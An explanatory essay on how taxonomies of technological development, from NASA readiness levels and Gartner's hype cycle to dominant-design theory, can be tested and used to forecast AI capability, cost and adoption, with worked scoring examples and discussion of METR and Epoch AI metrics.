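# Taxonomies of technological development and their use in forecasting AI

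## What a taxonomy of technological development is, and how it could help a forecast

A taxonomy of technological development sorts technologies, or the phases of a single technology, into classes that its users expect to develop differently. Historians and economists built many of these taxonomies to explain the past. Forecasters use them to place a new technology in a class, then take the history of the other members as a guide to its future.

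*Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) dates modern technology forecasting to about 1945, when a committee under the engineer Theodore von Karman surveyed wartime research for the US Army Air Forces. It divides the methods now in use into expert judgement, extrapolation from historical data, models, and scenarios. Taxonomies matter most for extrapolation. A forecaster with historical data can extend the technology's own past trend or reason from similar technologies. These two approaches often give different forecasts, and a taxonomy is useful in practice if knowing a technology's class gives a better forecast than extending its own trend.

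### Stages, genres and trajectories

A stage is a phase, such as laboratory prototype or mature product, that technologies go through in a fixed order, at least in theory. *Some examples of technology timelines*, a short survey by Sempere from around 2020, gives dates for the mobile phone. Telephones went into trains in 1918 and into cars in 1946. The first handheld phone, in 1973, weighed a kilogram. The model that opened the first American commercial network in 1983 gave thirty minutes of talk after ten hours of charging. Mass production followed in the 1990s. A forecaster in 1983 who recognised an early commercial product could reasonably have expected lighter phones and a mass market. She could not have worked out from the stage alone when these would arrive, unless comparable products had spent similar lengths of time in each stage.

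A genre is a group of technologies that develop in a similar way. Contact lenses belong to the genre of slow public improvement. In 1888 a German ophthalmologist fitted glass lenses that wearers could bear for a couple of hours at a time. Plastic lenses came in 1939, smaller ones in 1949 and oxygen-permeable materials in the 1970s and 1980s, and Sempere could find no point at which the lenses had "become good". The iPhone belongs to another genre, since Apple developed it in secret and released a product well ahead of its competitors. Sempere suggested that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work, might develop in either way. He also listed flying cars, which are possible in principle but have never caught on, and perpetual motion machines, which are impossible. A genre gives the forecaster a qualitative expectation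 about how gradual the progress will look and how much warning outsiders will have, but it does not give a date.

A trajectory is the path of a technology's performance or cost over time or, in the work of some historians, the direction in which its engineers keep improving it. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) assembled cost data on 53 technologies and modelled each technology's cost as falling exponentially at its own rate. The rates differ widely. Solar panels have become much cheaper over the decades, while coal, they note, costs about what it did in 1890. Forecasting from a trajectory requires a run of consistent measurements, which the other two kinds of classification do not need, but it produces a numerical estimate for a given date, with an error range.

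The three kinds overlap. Speech recognition's stage is a mature product, its genre is long public improvement, and its trajectory is a falling error rate. Someone who says that AI "is like" speech recognition may mean any of these.

### Capability, cost and adoption

A forecast must also specify what it predicts. In *Technology forecasting*, the engineering association IEEE names capability (what a system can do), cost (what it takes to obtain a given level of performance) and diffusion, or adoption (how widely people and firms use the system).

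A technology's capability and its adoption can follow almost completely different paths. Engineers have built flying-car prototypes since at least 1926, and Sempere reports that companies will sell one to a buyer with $100,000 and a pilot's licence. Fuel consumption, noise and regulation have nevertheless kept adoption close to zero. In speech recognition and machine translation, capability rose steadily but adoption jumped. By Sempere's account, going from 55% to 75% accuracy made little practical difference because both were very bad, whereas going from 75% to 95% took the technology from unusable to ubiquitous. A scheme that files speech recognition under "gradual" therefore describes its capability correctly but not its adoption.

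Researchers already track capability, cost and use separately for AI. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, lists the falling price of a given level of AI performance and the growth of near-daily use as findings distinct from any capability score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has devised a measure that relates capability to cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, in which six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, which human volunteers had already made much faster. METR put the human cost of each further 1% speed-up at about $2,500, though this figure is very uncertain. It then estimated for each model the budget at which human and machine would achieve the same improvement. The machine is the better buy only below that budget. The estimates ranged from $0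 to $3,300, so the best models could do some of this work, but people were still cheaper for larger research budgets.

### Reference classes, base rates and hindcasts

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to form expectations about a new one. For AI, the French safety centre CeSIA suggests earlier technological revolutions, or other optimising processes such as biological evolution. Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines* mentions ambitious technologies and notable mathematical conjectures. People disagree about which of these is the right class.

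A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class. Sempere counts 34 countries that tried to obtain a nuclear bomb, of which 9 succeeded, a base rate of about 26%. The history of 6 of the 25 failures is uncertain, and without them the rate is 9 in 28, or 32%. Some of the other countries that failed hardly tried. Sempere contrasts Israel and North Korea with Switzerland, whose programme produced mostly committees and reports. Counting only determined attempts would raise the rate further, even though building a bomb would be no easier.

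How a researcher collects cases can also skew the rate. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, the author concedes as "basically right" an objection that the sample drew heavily on a project about sudden jumps. The sample left out important technologies that had developed without a jump, and AI may also develop without one.

A hindcast is a forecast made with only the data available at a past date, which the forecaster then scores against what followed. Farmer and Lafond test their cost model in this way. They stand, as it were, at a past year, estimate a technology's rate of change from the last few yearly changes (five, in most of their tests), and forecast every later year for which they have data. They record the errors, move the window forward one year and repeat. With *m* yearly changes in the window, a series of *T* years allows

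[*T* − (*m* + 1)] × [*T* − *m*] / 2

forecasts. For *m* = 5 that makes 105 forecasts from a 20-year series and 595 from a 40-year series. Well-documented technologies therefore dominate the average error unless the researcher corrects for it. The windows also overlap, so 595 forecasts are worth far less than 595 independent trials.

To hindcast a taxonomy, the forecaster must assign the class, as well as estimate the trend, using only what people knew at the time.

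### Three tests of a classification

The first test of a taxonomy is therefore whether forecasters can place a technology in its class before they know the outcome. Machine translation suggests that this is hard. In 1954 researchers at Georgetown and IBM automatically translated some sixty Russian sentences and claimed that the problem would be solved in three to five years. An observer that year might have expected machine translation to arrive suddenly. By 1966 the enthusiasm was over, and the flying car would have seemed a better comparison. Google Translate moved to neural networks in 2016, and machine translation now seems to belong with technologies that progress slowly for a long time and then abruptly become useful. Classification is unreliable even in hindsight. Sempere had believed that software for reading printed text became good in the 2010s, until he found that it was already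 pretty good in the mid-1970s.

The second test is whether the classes differ in outcome. If secret projects succeed as often as public ones and take as long, knowing that a project is secret doesn't improve a forecast of its success or timing. The difference must also not simply result from how the classes were defined. If technologies are classed as "breakthroughs" because they progressed quickly, that class will show faster progress than the rest, but it can't help forecast a technology whose progress is still to come.

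The third and hardest test is whether the classified forecast beats a plain extension of the technology's own trend. The comparison is fair only if both forecasts start from the same date, extend equally far ahead and are scored by the same rule. The forecaster should also fix the method of extension beforehand, because there are many, and anyone who chooses afterwards can pick one that the taxonomy beats. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, includes a comparison in which every model gave acceptable forecasts and none was best on all data sets. A taxonomy probably has its best chance where the trend is about to break, since the National Research Council warns that extrapolation becomes harder to rely on when the forces behind the past trend change substantially.

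An invented example shows how closely the tests depend on each other. Of 100 technologies, 30 succeed, and a forecaster who knows only this gives each a 30% chance. The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). A lower score is better. Here each of the 30 successes contributes 0.7² and each of the 70 failures contributes 0.3², so the mean is 0.21.

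Now suppose that the technologies fall into two classes of 50, with success rates of 50% and 10%. A forecaster who uses the right rate for each class scores 0.17. If a fifth of each class is misclassified as the other, the success rate of the group labelled "promising" falls to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%, and the rate of the other group rises to 18%. The score then worsens to about 0.196, even if the forecaster knows these new rates.

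| What the forecaster uses | Probabilities stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall base rate | 30% for all | 0.210 |
| Two classes, every technology placed correctly | 50% and 10% | 0.170 |
| Two classes, a fifth of each misplaced, rates corrected | 42% and 18% | 0.196 |
| Two classes, a fifth of each misplaced, rates not corrected | 50% and 10% | 0.202 |

The loss is so large because the gain from classifying equals the variance of the class success rates. With perfect placement, each class lies 20 points from the average, so the gain is 0.2² = 0.04. Misplacing a fifth reduces the distance to 12 points and the gain to 0.12² = 0.0144, a loss of 64%. A forecaster who does not notice the misplacement does worse. Her score rises linearly with the misplaced share. At one quarter it reaches 0.21, the same as without the classification, and beyond that the classification makes her forecasts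 worse.

The example compares the classes only with the overall base rate. If extending each technology's own trend scored 0.18, it would do worse than perfect classification but better than classification with a fifth of the technologies misplaced.

A forecast can also combine the class average with the technology's own trend. Suppose that members of a class improve by 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between them, and that a new member's first five years give an estimate of 20%, with a standard error of 5 points. The two estimates are equally precise, so under the usual statistical assumptions the best estimate is halfway between them, at 15%. After twenty years at the same pace, the standard error has halved, the technology's own record gets four-fifths of the weight, and the best estimate is 18%. The class average therefore helps most when the technology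 is young. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) builds on a similar idea for adoption, using regularities in how technologies spread to forecast the shift to renewable energy.

### How researchers measure progress in AI

Applying a taxonomy to AI requires a measure of capability, and the choice of measure affects which class AI seems to belong to. The simplest measure is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) discusses a distinction between evaluations of a specific task and evaluations of a broader ability, and most benchmarks are closer to the first kind. A benchmark score also cannot exceed 100%, so its curve must eventually flatten even if models keep improving.

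METR's time horizon has no such ceiling in principle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead. It runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve for the chance of success against task length. With length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

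*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the human time, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work unattended. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and results on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and an experienced employee would often be quicker.

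The horizon depends heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. It also reported error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, even before the best models began to exhaust its tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) pointed out that METR's range for one leading model ran from 5 to 66 hours. In November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

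Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) comes closer to measuring broad ability. It combines many benchmarks into one scale, so models can still be compared over time after the older tests have become too easy. Epoch now calculates it with a Bayesian statistical model, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to Barry (2026) in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The scale has no natural unit, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores, and ten points cannot be converted directly into hours of human work, dollars saved or numbers of users.

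## Stages from the laboratory to widespread use

Most stage schemes give an order but no dates, and they track different things. Readiness levels record how realistically engineers have tested a system, the hype cycle tracks expectations, and economists' sequences track adoption.

### Technology readiness levels

NASA invented the most widely used scheme, technology readiness levels (TRLs). By NASA's account, the researcher Stan Sadin conceived a seven-level scale in 1974, and the agency formally defined the levels in 1989 and moved to nine in the 1990s. Researchers and mission planners had disagreed about when a technology was ready to fly, and the levels gave them a common language. The US Department of Defense has required TRLs in new procurement programmes since 2001, and the European Commission adopted a slightly altered version for its research funding.

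*Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) sets out a criterion and a relative cost for each level. *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020), a report for the European Commission, groups the levels by where the testing happens.

| Level | What the engineers must have done | Where | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported basic principles | Laboratory | Very low |
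| 2 | Formulated a concept or application | Laboratory | Very low |
| 3 | Proved the critical function by analysis and experiment | Laboratory | Low |
| 4 | Made the components work together | Laboratory | Probably several times level 3 |
| 5 | Tested the components in realistic conditions | Simulated environment | Several times level 4 |
| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype in realistic conditions | Simulated environment | A fraction of level 7, or nearly the same if the test must take place in space |
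| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype where the system will operate | Real environment | A large fraction of level 8 |
| 8 | Completed the system and passed its qualification tests | Real environment | Usually the highest |
| 9 | Operated the finished system successfully | Real environment | Less than level 8 |

Mankins gave costs but no durations, so the scale gives only the order of the levels, and technologies do not always follow that order. He noted that some skip levels 6 and 7, because those demonstrations serve mainly to reassure managers. Upgrades also go back down the scale. A new engine for an existing launch vehicle, for example, starts again at whatever level its own testing justifies. By the same rule, a new AI model inside an established product would not receive the product's level 9 rating.

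A low readiness level may warn of delay. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) cites a study of 62 US defence programmes. Those whose technologies had reached level 7 by the start of system development finished practically on time and on budget. Among the rest, development costs grew by 32% on average and schedules slipped by 20 months. This is useful to a programme manager, but the delay is measured against an existing schedule. Programmes with immature technologies may also have been more ambitious, and would perhaps have run late anyway.

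Olechowski and her co-authors also interviewed engineers and managers at seven organisations, including NASA, BP and Google, and drew up a list of fifteen problems. One is that assessors usually rate each component separately, although many failures occur where components meet. An engineer at the power-systems company Alstom told them that a technology is not ready unless it integrates with what surrounds it. Other problems are that the assessments are subjective, the scale is imprecise, and the scale does not show how much work it takes to move up a level. The last of these matters most for forecasting, because two technologies at level 4 may need very different amounts of work to reach level 5.

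### Applying readiness levels to AI

Lavin and Renard (2020), in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, adapted the levels to machine learning to impose discipline on engineers' development process, which they considered rushed. Martínez-Plumed and his co-authors, whose aim was closer to forecasting, wanted to know how far various AI technologies were from the market. They found that assigning each technology a single level made little sense. For example, a program that translates weather reports may be a finished product while one that can translate anything is still a research project.

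Their solution is a chart with two axes. For each technology they define several degrees of generality, from a narrow version that works in one controlled setting to a broad one that copes with almost anything. They then judge the readiness level of each version from the scientific and industrial literature, and a panel of specialists reviews the result. Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in the second edition of *AI Watch*, gave these ratings among others:

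| Technology | Narrow version | Intermediate version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants | Level 9: set written queries in one domain | Levels 7–9: spoken queries in many domains | Levels 1–3: open-ended conversation, learning and anticipating the user's habits |
| Negotiation agents | Level 9: fixed rules, similar opponents | Levels 3–5: complex rules, similar opponents | Levels 1–3: complex rules, varied and possibly deceptive opponents |
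| Inspection drones | Level 9: inspection only | Level 7: simple maintenance | Levels 2–3: dexterous repairs |

The charts also show a weakness in how funders use the levels. Researchers can raise a technology's readiness level just by narrowing the technology, so a call for proposals that requires a high level tempts them to solve a simplified problem in a domain chosen to suit their technique.

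Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggested two ways to forecast from such charts. The first is to look at the chart's shape. If readiness declines gently as generality rises, the fundamental ideas probably exist already and progress could be smooth. A steep drop suggests that the next version needs new discoveries and may be a long way off. The second is to draw the chart for several past dates and see how it moved. For virtual assistants, they put the relevant research of the 2000s at levels 3 to 7 and the products that followed Apple's Siri in the 2010s at levels 7 to 9, an advance that took roughly a decade. But they also observed that some large technology companies have gone from a new technique to a working product in less than a year, so the time virtual assistants took is a poor guide to how long the next case will take.

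Virtual assistants soon provided a test of the first method. In 2022 their chart had such a steep drop, from levels 7–9 for the intermediate version to levels 1–3 for the broad one. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and within months millions of people were having open-ended conversations with it on almost any subject. ChatGPT did little at first to learn a user's routines or anticipate needs, so it did not meet the whole description of the broad version, and a strict assessor could have kept the rating low. But a forecaster who had taken the steep drop as a sign of slow progress would have been badly wrong about what people could soon buy. According to the same report, the broad version might be rising fast because of heavy investment, so a reader could have drawn either forecast from it.

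Its few dated predictions came from expert judgement rather than from the scale. One was that maintenance drones would go from level 7 to level 9 in three to five years. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledged that "we are still terribly bad at predicting" which capabilities and products will become real, even in the short term.

Better measurement would help assign a technology to a readiness level, though not predict when it will reach the next one. They considered using benchmark scores as evidence for a level, but a single score can hide uneven performance. A face-recognition system that scores 70% may be good enough for some uses but make most of its errors on one kind of image, such as noisy photographs. It would then be ready for use only on clear pictures. They proposed requiring much higher scores, such as 99%, before assigning a level. *RAIL* (2026) uses an automatic classifier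 to assess AI readiness.

Level 9 should not be confused with wide use. The 2020 edition explicitly left out deployment costs, regulation, labour markets and social acceptance.

### Ladders that compare AI with people

Other scales rank AI by how its performance compares with people's, rather than by how engineers have tested it. In "Levels of AGI" (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed five levels above "no AI". An "emerging" system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. A "competent" one performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They applied these levels separately to narrow and general systems, and rated AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as superhuman narrow AI and the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging general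 AI.

In its 2025 AI Capability Indicators, the OECD rates AI on nine separate five-level scales instead of giving one overall rating. The scales cover abilities such as language, problem solving, vision and handling objects, and level 5 means full human equivalence. The OECD placed the leading systems of late 2024 at level 3 in language and vision, and at level 2 in problem solving and social interaction.

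It is hard to assign a single level to a system as uneven as GPT-5, which always completed some of METR's tasks of around two hours and always failed others. Such a record would seem very odd in a skilled professional. One could call GPT-5 competent based on the tasks it completed or emerging based on those it failed, and an average would describe neither group.

The label also depends on which tasks the assessor includes. Suppose a general system counts as competent if it matches the median skilled adult on most tasks. A system that does so on 55 out of 100 tasks is competent. If the assessor adds fifteen tasks that it fails, it passes 55 out of 115, or 48%, and drops to emerging even though the system hasn't changed. Using nine separate scales reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because language and vision each cover many tasks.

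A technology's current level also doesn't predict how long it will take to reach the next one. Morris and colleagues chose their percentiles because people find them meaningful, and moving from the 50th to the 90th percentile need not take the same amount of work as moving from the 90th to the 99th. They expected the rate of progress between levels to vary. A forecaster could record when AI reached each earlier level and assume the intervals will follow a regular pattern, but this would extrapolate AI's own trend from only about five data points. A continuous measure such as METR's time horizon would work better because it also captures progress between levels.

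Scales of development stages still help forecasters specify what they are predicting. "Expert-level general AI by 2035" is clearer than "AGI by 2035" if the forecaster says which tasks count.

### The hype cycle

The hype cycle describes how expectations of a technology change. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, introduced it in 1995. In the first stage, the technology trigger, a breakthrough or an early demonstration attracts publicity, often before any usable product exists. Success stories then raise enthusiasm to a peak of inflated expectations. When trials produce disappointing results, interest falls into a trough of disillusionment and some suppliers go out of business. On the slope of enlightenment, improved products appear and more firms pay for pilot projects. In the last stage, the plateau of productivity, mainstream adoption begins to grow quickly.

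Gartner presents the chart as a guide for clients deciding whether to invest early, proceed cautiously or wait. The curve itself shows only the order of the stages. Gartner's analysts use their own judgement to mark each technology with an estimated range of years until it reaches the plateau.

In the main academic test of the hype cycle, *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) combined Gartner's annual reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009 and followed the 46 technologies in them. For tidal power, solar panels and electricity generation from gasified coal, they also compared Gartner's placements with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised the approach and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model, so that analysts could calculate a technology's position in the cycle.

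Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked again for hype cycles in Gartner's data and reported inconsistencies. They used the same 46 technologies and the same years as the earlier paper, so the two papers amount to one test in one sector. The data also cover only seven annual reports, so a technology that needs ten years to pass from trigger to plateau could not complete the cycle within them, even if it followed the curve exactly.

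Broader counts also give little support to the hype cycle. In August 2024, The Economist traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth went through the whole sequence, from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Many others spread without those swings. About six in ten of those that fell into the trough never recovered. Michael Mullany's 2016 review of Gartner's charts since 2000 found that few technologies had an identifiable cycle and that the charts had missed most of the period's important technologies at an early stage.

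If 40% of technologies in the trough recover, as The Economist estimates, a forecaster who trusts the curve and gives each one a 100% chance of recovery will be wrong six times in ten, for a Brier score of 0.6. A forecaster who uses the 40% base rate will get a better score of 0.24. The base rate is therefore useful, but it comes from counting outcomes, not from the shape of the curve. Using it would also require recognising the trough at the time, which is much harder than identifying it afterwards.

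In "Mirage of maturity" (2026), Akiyama, Long and Yoshida argued that social dynamics alone can produce the curve's rise, fall and recovery in expectations, whatever the state of the technology. If so, disappointment about AI would be weak evidence that its capabilities had stopped improving, and renewed enthusiasm would be equally weak evidence that they had matured.

### Brooks's four time scales

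The roboticist Rodney Brooks is unusual in attaching durations to the stages. His *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* argues that people make bad predictions because they jump between processes that run at different speeds. He estimates that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to become solid laboratory demonstrations, and sometimes much longer. Hype can build far faster. In mid-2025 San Francisco's buses had no advertisements for "AI agents", but soon afterwards almost every bus that advertised AI had them. Software typically takes twenty years or more to go from a well-engineered product to use at scale, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the economy takes over fifty years of continuous deployment at scale.

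He supports the research figure with the history of neural networks. The first computational models of neurons appeared in 1943, and a recognisable ancestor of today's artificial neurons followed in 1960. In 2012 an image-recognition result made deep learning famous, and large language models followed about a decade later. For hardware he cites self-driving cars. He attended a talk in 1987 about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich, and first rode in a predecessor of Waymo's robotaxis in 2012. Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

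These forecasts can be checked, but it is hard to decide which year to count from. Bell Labs began developing Unix in 1969, the free version called Linux dates from 1991, and Microsoft adopted Linux in 2012. Brooks's example of slow software therefore took 43 years or 21, depending on whether Linux counts as a new product. The same ambiguity affects AI, where a twenty-year period ends in 2032 if counted from the deep-learning result of 2012 but in 2042 if counted from the release of ChatGPT.

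Brooks also illustrates his durations with selected cases and does not count how often technologies moved faster. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues put mass adoption at seventy years for electricity but only twenty for the internet. Two technologies are too few to establish a trend, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warned that the acceleration might stop, for instance because older populations are more reluctant to adopt innovations. Still, the comparison suggests that a duration taken from the whole history of technology may be too long for a product that people can use on devices they already own.

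ChatGPT doesn't fit easily with the twenty-year figure. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, less than three years after the release. Brooks could reasonably answer that he means businesses rebuilding their work around software, a much more demanding standard than a person asking a chatbot a question.

### Why adoption might take decades

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will be adopted slowly. They distinguished the invention of AI methods, such as a new kind of model, from innovation, the development of products that use those methods. Adoption follows when people and firms begin to use the products, and diffusion occurs as use spreads and organisations change around it. They gave only a rough duration for this sequence, expecting the economic effects to unfold over decades because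 people and institutions change slowly even when methods improve fast.

One of their examples is a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital that has had this experience will want long trials before it trusts the next product, and regulators will probably require them where mistakes can kill.

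Economists define general-purpose technologies as those that spread through most of the economy, keep improving, and prompt further inventions in the industries that use them. Steam, electricity and computers are the usual examples. Paul David's "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990) uses electrification to explain why the benefits of such technologies can arrive late. Commercial power stations opened in the United States in the early 1880s, yet electric motors supplied only about half of the mechanical power in American factories by around 1920. At first, many owners replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the factory to suit the flow of work. This required new buildings, new methods and managers who understood them.

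Statistics can make the delay look even longer. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm assigns ten of them to redesigning its work around AI, and output drops to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10%, because the statistics count the ten workers' wages but not the new procedures they created. When the redesign is finished, the same 100 workers make 115 units, and measured productivity rises sharply. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this fall and later rise the productivity J-curve. A forecaster who sees flat productivity figures therefore can't tell until later whether a technology is useless or firms are investing heavily in it.

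### Replies to the argument for slow adoption

The most serious reply is that AI may need less reorganisation than electricity did. In "Situational Awareness" (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner expected systems that a firm could take on much like a remote employee, with access to the usual documents, messages and software. Firms have to redesign tasks around the weaknesses of today's tools, but a system that could do the whole job would fit into an existing position. If he is right, adoption could stay slow for years and then speed up abruptly once capability passes some threshold, so early adoption rates would be a poor basis for forecasting later ones.

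Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025). They pointed out that professionals, including doctors, already consult chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve a system. This informal use avoids procurement, retraining and much of the regulation that slowed earlier technologies. But it probably does less to change how a hospital runs, just as David's factories gained little until their layout changed.

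Another reply is that some consequences do not depend on wide adoption. A few laboratories using AI to speed up AI research, or a few criminals using it for cyberattacks, could have large effects while most firms had barely begun to use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly that firms will keep people in charge of important decisions for as long as AI's reliability lags behind its ability, because someone has to be responsible when a system makes a serious mistake. The remaining disagreement is about how far capable AI can remove the obstacles to its own use. A dynamo couldn't redesign a factory or retrain its managers, but an AI system might help with both, and if it did, estimates based on how long electricity took to spread would be too long. The history of technologies that lacked this ability can't settle the question. For now, those estimates seem more reliable for hospitals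 and power grids than for software firms, where mistakes do less harm and the staff already work on computers.

### What the adoption figures measure

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks enterprises with at least ten employees whether they use any of several AI technologies. The share using at least one was 8% in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. In 2025, about 55% of large enterprises used AI, compared with 17% of small ones. These figures count a firm that uses speech recognition in one office the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI.

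These figures allow a rough comparison between a stage scheme and an extension of the trend. Because adoption cannot exceed 100%, a common method is to extend the odds, the ratio of users to non-users. Between 2023 and 2025 the odds rose from 8:92 to 20:80, a factor of about 2.9. At that pace, the share of users would reach about 42% in 2027 and about 67% in 2029. Under Brooks's rule, software would not reach use at scale until the 2030s or 2040s.

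The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the extrapolation covers any use of AI, while Brooks has in mind firms that have re-engineered their business. The extrapolation is also fragile. It rests on three annual surveys, assumes that every firm will eventually use AI, and does not account for the slightly slower growth of the odds in the second year. It is still a better starting point than a rule about software in general for forecasting how many European firms will report some use in 2027. Eurostat's series contains almost no information about when AI will have changed how most firms work, while the stage schemes at least offer past cases.

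User counts also don't measure how much people use a product. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but estimated that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cited this gap to dispute the claim that AI was spreading faster than the personal computer had, and added that a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot.

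None of these numbers measures capability. A firm may leave a capable system unused because of its price, a legal worry or a manager's habits, and another may buy a poor one because its competitors have. If laboratories stopped improving their models tomorrow, the share of firms using AI could keep rising for years, as factories kept installing electric motors long after the motor was proven. A model's time horizon could also double within months with almost no effect on the results of next year's Eurostat survey.

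## Technological paradigms and dominant designs

Two technologies can be at the same stage of development even if their engineers work in completely different ways. Economists of innovation therefore also classify technologies by the approach their engineers share. This matters to forecasters because a trend may break when engineers change their approach.

### Paradigms and trajectories

Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, borrowed the idea of a paradigm from the philosophy of science. A technological paradigm is a shared way of posing and solving problems. Engineers who work within one agree on which problems deserve attention, which scientific principles to use and what counts as an improvement. A trajectory is the path of ordinary improvement within the paradigm, usually through better trade-offs between qualities such as an engine's power, weight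 and fuel consumption.

Engineers who built circuits from vacuum tubes tried to make the tubes smaller and longer-lasting. After they turned to semiconductors, they measured progress by how many components they could fit on a chip. Someone who extrapolated the trend in tube size might have predicted the development of tubes accurately but still been very wrong about computers.

Dosi offered no model for predicting which new paradigm will emerge. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, explain why this is difficult. Many groups pursue rival approaches at the same time, and competition selects the winners mostly after the approaches have been tried. Engineers know a great deal about what they are looking for, but their forecasts are still often wrong.

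### From new products to better production

William Abernathy and James Utterback developed the idea of a dominant design in the 1970s from the history of the car industry. Utterback describes three phases in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*. In the fluid phase, a few producers sell crude, expensive products to customers who value something unusual the products can do. Nobody knows what most users will want, so the products change often, and producers rely on skilled workers and general-purpose machines that can adapt. In the transitional phase, at least one design becomes stable enough to make in volume, and producers put more effort into how they make it. In the specific phase, standard products compete mainly on price. Specialised plants make them cheaply, but altering the product now means altering the plant, so both change in small steps.

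The specific phase begins when a dominant design emerges. Such a design usually combines features that earlier products introduced separately. Utterback's examples include the sealed cooling unit in home refrigerators and the standardised diesel locomotive. A forecaster who recognises a dominant design can expect lower prices, fewer producers and little change in the basic product. This is mostly a forecast about cost, and the model does not predict how fast prices will fall.

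### The cycle of breakthroughs and standards

Abernathy and Utterback thought that an industry settles on a dominant design only once. Anderson and Tushman proposed a repeating cycle in *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990). A breakthrough, which they call a technological discontinuity, starts an "era of ferment" in which new designs compete with the old technology and with each other. A dominant design ends the ferment, and small improvements follow until the next breakthrough.

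They tested this on cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. In earlier work they had tracked a performance measure for each product, such as the daily output of the largest cement kiln or the speed of a minicomputer's processor. They had then looked for years in which the best machine improved far more than usual. They counted a design as dominant if it, or a narrow range of similar designs, made up more than 50% of new sales or installations and kept a 50% share for at least four years.

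Anderson and Tushman found that a single standard generally followed each breakthrough when patents were not a significant factor. The standard was never the original version of the breakthrough, and it performed below the best technology available. Sales always peaked after the standard emerged. The length of the era of ferment depended on how the breakthrough affected existing skills. Anderson and Tushman had predicted a longer era when the breakthrough made those skills obsolete. Most of the technical progress occurred during the eras of ferment.

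Two of these regularities are less informative than they look. In a growing industry, sales will tend to peak late whatever happens to the designs. And if researchers identify breakthroughs by unusually fast improvement, the periods around them will contain much of the progress almost by definition. The finding that the first version never became the standard is more useful, because the definitions don't guarantee it. Still, the evidence comes from only three industries.

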